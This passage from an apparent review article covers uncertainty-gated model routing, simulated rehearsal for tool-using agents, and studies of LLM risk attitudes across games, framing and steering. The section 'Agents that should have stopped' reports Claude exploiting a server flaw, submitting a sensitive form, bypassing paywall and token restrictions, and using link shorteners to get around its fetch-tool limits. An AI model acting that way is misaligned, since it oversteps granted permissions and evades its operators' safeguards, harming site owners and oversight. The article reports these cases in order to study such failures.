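| One choice of model per task | 30% | 57% |
| Random steps | 30% | 60% |
| Disagreement among repeated samples | 38% | 66% |
| StepGate | 30% | 69% |
| Larger model only | 100% | 82% |

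Choosing between the small and larger models at each step was significantly better than choosing once per task. StepGate's lead over using the larger model at random steps was 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 18.8, so most of its gain over the small model could come from using the larger model at some steps, regardless of which ones.

There is no good evidence yet that the risk tiers themselves helped. In a separate test of 52 single actions, the small model alone made eight wrong actions in tier R2, and StepGate made two. But a version of StepGate without the risk information made only three, while using the larger model equally often and completing as many tasks. The test contained no R3 actions, where the tiers should matter most. The classifier also predicts only whether the small model will be wrong, so it can hand over a step that the larger model would get wrong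 too.

### Rehearsing actions in a simulation

An agent can sometimes learn whether an action will fail without paying for the failure. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARTIS*, let an agent rehearse a task before doing it for real:

1. The agent attempts the whole task in a simulation, where a language model predicts what each tool would return.
2. The agent judges the attempt, notes what went wrong and tries again, up to five times by default.
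3. It condenses the attempts into one piece of advice, then carries out the task once in the real environment.

The simulator has to predict failures well, but failures are rare in ordinary training data. Zeng and colleagues therefore deliberately triggered unusual errors and weighted each example inversely to how common its outcome was for that tool. If a booking tool succeeds in 95 of 100 examples and returns a missing-permission error in the other five, each of those five gets 19 times the weight of a success.

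The table shows the share of multi-turn tasks completed on BFCL-v3, an earlier version of the tool-calling test. In step-by-step revision, the agent reconsiders each action before executing it, without using a simulator.

| Agent | Direct | Step-by-step revision | ARTIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.9% | 16.5% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.8% | 24.3% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.8% | 27.0% | 30.5% |

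A poor simulator can make rehearsal harmful. In an early version without the summary, Qwen3-8B acted as its own simulator and did worse than with no rehearsal. The full method was more robust, and even an untrained simulator helped on the basic category of tasks. Qwen3-8B completed 21.0% of these tasks without rehearsal, 25.5% with the untrained simulator, 27.0% with one trained on ordinary data, 29.5% with one trained to predict failures, and 30.5% when it rehearsed in a copy of the real environment. Rehearsal also requires an agent that can recognize its own mistakes. Two Llama 3 models gained little or nothing even with a perfect simulator.

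These results measure completed tasks, not harm avoided, and rehearsal would miss some of the most harmful errors. A simulator can predict that an email tool will report a missing address, but if the address is valid and belongs to the wrong person, an accurate simulator will predict that the email is sent. To notice the mistake, the agent would have to compare the recipient with the user's request. Looking up current records first may help. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) bases its simulations on read-only access to the real environment, so the agent can inspect those records without changing them.

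### Agents that should have stopped

An agent may also make a mistake by getting around an obstacle that was there for a reason. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

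A Korean-language summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that most cases were examples of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude couldn't finish the task as instructed and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The tasks were ordinary ones, such as searching the web and collecting data. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. It turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring measures.

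The basic threshold suggests one way such behaviour can arise. If an agent gains by finishing the task and loses nothing by breaking a rule, then $c=0$ and any workaround with a chance of success is worth trying. The cases don't show that Claude reasoned this way or that its training rewarded it.

An agent can be right that a workaround will succeed and still have no permission to use it, so better confidence estimates wouldn't have solved the problem. A developer could try to assign a large penalty to breaking a rule, but would then have to trust the agent to recognize the rule and weigh it correctly every time. A firm limit outside the model is simpler. In StepGate's design, low uncertainty never authorizes an action, and the surrounding program can require a person's approval however confident the agent is.

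## Do language models have stable attitudes to risk?

Language models differ in how much risk they take, and some keep the same ranking from most to least cautious across quite different tasks. Each model's absolute level of caution is much less stable. For example, a model that always chooses the safe option may usually gamble when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains. A model that describes itself as cautious may also not act cautiously. Reasoning models are more consistent, at least when they can calculate which option has the higher expected value.

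### Seeing danger and accepting it

An agent may choose cautiously because it believes a situation is dangerous or because it accepts very little danger. Suppose two agents must each decide whether to install an update on a live server or leave it to a person. Agent A puts the chance of failure at 20% and accepts up to 10%. Agent B puts it at 5% and accepts up to 2%, so both leave the update to a person.

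If the true chance is 5%, agent A is cautious because its belief is wrong, and better calibration would lead it to install the update. Agent B's belief is already correct, so only a higher limit would change its choice. Its 2% limit is right if a mistake does 49 times as much harm as a success does good, according to the threshold in the previous section.

A model with a stable attitude to risk therefore keeps the same limit when only something irrelevant changes, such as the wording of the request. It should still lower the limit when a mistake would do more harm.

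### Drones, patients and investments

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, measured belief and decision separately. Six models and 100 people did three tasks, and in each they rated the danger from 0 to 100:

- **Drone:** steer across a grid with walls and a hidden wind. Correcting for the wind counts as cautious, and pressing on towards the goal as risk-taking.
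- **Triage:** watch a patient's vital signs change and assign one of five levels of urgency. Assigning a less urgent level counts as risk-taking.
- **Investment:** divide money among three assets after seeing their recent prices. Putting more into the most volatile one counts as risk-taking.

For each model and task, Sun and colleagues fitted a curve $E(x)$ that gives the expected decision, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most risk-taking), at each danger rating $x$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Their measure of risk attitude is the curve's average height:

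$$A=\int_0^1E(x)\,dx$$

If two models both rate a patient's danger at 60, the one that assigns a less urgent level accepts more risk. On this measure, Grok 4 took the most risk of the six models in the drone task and the least in the other two tasks. The other five models kept the same order in all three tasks. From most to least cautious, they were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Max and GPT-5.2. Random rankings would agree this well less than once in 2,000 times, even allowing for the choice of which model to leave out. How sharply decisions changed as the danger rating rose was not stable across tasks.

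Sun and colleagues also repeated fixed situations 30 times. At a given danger rating, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common decision 99.7% of the time on average, compared with 80.3% for Grok 4. Qwen3 Max's danger ratings for the same drone conditions varied widely, with a standard deviation of about half their mean. But it always flew in the same style at a given rating.

The identical order is weaker evidence of a shared attitude than it seems, because models may use the 0-to-100 scale differently. If two models treat every patient identically but one habitually rates danger 20 points higher, the patients it rates 60 are less ill than those the other model rates 60. It therefore assigns them less urgent levels and appears to accept more risk. A habit like this could produce the same order in every task. In the drone task, the models gave their ratings after the flight, so a reckless flight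 with many collisions could itself have raised the rating.

People's attitudes to risk varied much more than the models' did. Sun and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback pushes models towards an average attitude, but they didn't test this. Six models would also usually span a narrower range than 100 people simply because there are fewer of them.

### Poker

In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), six models played no-limit Texas hold'em at six-seat tables. Before any shared cards appear, each player sees two private cards and decides whether to pay to stay in the hand. Participation is the share of hands in which a model chooses to pay at this stage, and Proactiveness is the share in which it raises the bet.

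Each model first played 30 sessions of 100 poker hands against copies of itself. GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands and raised in about 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered 18% to 23% and raised in 6% to 15%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell in between. At tables with one copy of each model, four of the six played much as before, but GPT-5.4 became more aggressive and Gemini more cautious. GPT-5.4 won 31% of the hands at these tables and Gemini 8%, though the study doesn't report the chips they lost in other hands.

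The researchers then raised the larger of the two forced bets from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200, while players still started with 1,000 chips. With each increase, Claude's Participation fell by an average of 4.8 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by 2.3. GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising, by 3.7 points per step. Gemini hardly changed, even when it alone started with fewer chips. Rong and colleagues point out that a model may look stable because it ignores signals of risk that should affect its play.

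Poker choices also mix belief with acceptance. A model that enters 45% of hands may accept more risk, or it may overrate weak cards.

The two studies agree only partly. GPT models took a lot of risk in both. Claude was the most cautious of the five consistent models in Sun and colleagues' tasks, but it entered more poker hands than Gemini, Qwen or DeepSeek in the other study. The model versions differed between the studies, so either the version or the task could explain the change in Claude's behavior.

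### Gains and losses

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people's choices depart from expected utility. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. One common version gives an outcome $x$ the value

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{0.88}&\text{for gains}\\-2.25\,(-x)^{0.88}&\text{for losses}\end{cases}$$

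Suppose 600 people are in danger. One programme saves 200 for certain, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. If outcomes are counted as lives saved, the formula gives the certain option a value of $200^{0.88}\approx106$ and the gamble $600^{0.88}/3\approx93$, so the certain option scores higher. If they are counted as deaths, the values are about −439 and −418, so the gamble scores higher. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, but the choice reverses even without this adjustment.

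Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave choices of this kind to models that answered without reasoning first. The models either chose at once or first opened as many as four of seven cards with more information about the options. The table lists how often they chose the safe option, first with gain wording and then with loss wording.

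| Model | No cards | Up to four cards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 100% / 96% |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 100% / 94% |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 100% / 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 98% / 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 99% / 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 100% / 34% |

Reading more before choosing narrowed the gap for every model except GPT-4o-mini. But most of the cards listed reasons against the gamble, so they may have made models choose the safe option more often without making them less sensitive to wording.

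Wording can also change how risky a model says an action is. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice on 240 medical, financial, career and legal decisions. Each prompt gave either the chance of success (for example, 20%) or the matching chance of failure (80%). The change in wording shifted the advice between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4% of cases, but reversed it between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6%. On a five-point scale, the models rated the action an average of 0.29 points riskier when the prompt gave the chance of failure. The difference was 0.54 points when success was least likely. A change of wording can therefore make a model more cautious by raising the risk it reports, even if it is willing to accept as much risk as before.

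### Models that can calculate the answer

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models on three pairs of gambles and found that reasoning models depended much less on wording. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose almost the same way whether the prompt described gains or losses, and whichever option came first. Their choices correlated at 0.86 or more with those of a program that always picks the option with the highest average payoff. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlation was below 0.5. Comparisons between open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes this difference.

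Both this study and Zhang and colleagues' tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in the latter its advice changed with the wording in 32.6% of cases. A likely explanation is that the gambles gave exact payoffs, so the model could calculate an average, while the requests for advice described benefits and harms only in words. Most agent tasks are more like the requests for advice.

Ge and colleagues also fitted prospect theory to the choices, but the results are a poor guide to risk attitudes. When fitted to the same human choices, one version of the theory gave a risk parameter of 0.87, which is close to neutral, and another gave 0.04, which means strong avoidance of risk.

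### Assigned roles and training

Telling a model to be cautious or aggressive easily changes its answers to a questionnaire. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, asked models 13 questions about financial risk, with higher scores meaning more risk-taking. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 with a neutral prompt, 15.9 with a cautious one and 44.6 with an aggressive one. Switching the prompt between English and Chinese also changed how cautious GPT-4o and o1-mini were in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), which had them answer as if they were real survey respondents. Both models were generally more cautious than the people they imitated.

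Giving a model a precise risk attitude was harder. Wang and colleagues put up to 40 example choices in the prompt, all following one target attitude, but the models didn't learn to match it. Fine-tuning on pairs of preferred and rejected choices worked much better. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's choices then matched the target attitude in 91% to 98% of new lotteries, depending on the target.

Training a model to seek risk in lotteries also changed its willingness to take risks in other questions, mostly those about money and much less those about health, ethics or social life. The training also lowered the model's ratings of how risky various activities are.

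### Whether questionnaires predict choices

Questionnaires about risk are easy to give to a model, but the answers predict little about what it does. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 11 models on a game where each card turned over may bring a gain or a loss, and asked them how they intended to play. The correlation between stated intention and play was 0.22 within one conversation and 0.12 across separate ones, so intentions accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in play. Answers to broad personality questions didn't predict play at all. Assigning the models characters made their self-descriptions more consistent between conversations, but didn't make their play match those descriptions.

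In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason inside four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They added a fixed pattern to each model's activations, then had the model answer questionnaires and play two games, the card game and one about inflating a balloon without bursting it. Patterns built from descriptions of a risk-taking person clearly changed self-descriptions in 31 of 40 tests and behaviour in none of 40. When the researchers instead built the patterns from the model's own past choices, behaviour changed in all 16 tests, but there was little effect on self-descriptions.

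The patterns built from choices also kept only 7% of their effect in the other game. If these models had one internal setting for risk, a pattern that raised risk-taking with cards should have raised it with balloons too.

### Are these attitudes only effects of the prompt?

One objection to such tests is that they measure a reaction to one prompt, and that another prompt would have produced another attitude. The framing results support this objection. GPT-4.1 looks extremely cautious when the choices are worded as gains and fairly bold when they are worded as losses, and neither result is better evidence of its real attitude.

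However, Sun and colleagues gave all six models the same instructions within each task, and Rong and colleagues did the same in poker, so the prompt alone can't explain why the models behaved differently. Differences between models can also persist when a change of wording shifts every model's choices. Without cards, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o-mini chose the safe option least often with both gain and loss wording. Some choices barely depend on wording, as the reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' test show.

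There is therefore stronger evidence that models differ in their caution than that any one model has a fixed level of it. The most direct test of the objection would be to reword the tasks and see whether the order of the models changed, but neither July study did this. A ranking can help a developer choose between models, but it doesn't show how much risk the chosen model will accept in a particular task.

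### Asking an agent to be careful

If a user writes "be careful", the agent may rate dangers higher, accept less danger, or only describe itself as careful. The user can't tell which from the agent's assurances. The instruction also doesn't specify what to be careful about. An agent trying to avoid breaking a server may put off a security update, and that delay carries its own risk.

An instruction about a specific action, such as "ask me before you delete a file or email anyone outside the company", is easier to follow and to check. In the steering experiment, patterns built from task instructions such as "flip as many cards as possible" changed behaviour, but only 32% of the effect remained after the researchers removed cues about quantity. An instruction that works in one task may therefore do little in another that needs a different kind of caution.

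A developer can measure how much risk an agent accepts by stating the chance of failure in the prompt. The developer sets this chance at 1%, 5% or 20% and records the level at which the agent stops acting. Repeating the test with the equivalent chances of success (99%, 95% and 80%) shows whether wording changes this limit. If it does, a program can put all probabilities into one standard form before the agent sees them. In a smaller test by Zhang and colleagues, advice changed in 6.7% of cases with this step, down from 34.2% without it. The developer should repeat the measurement for each new model version and kind of task.
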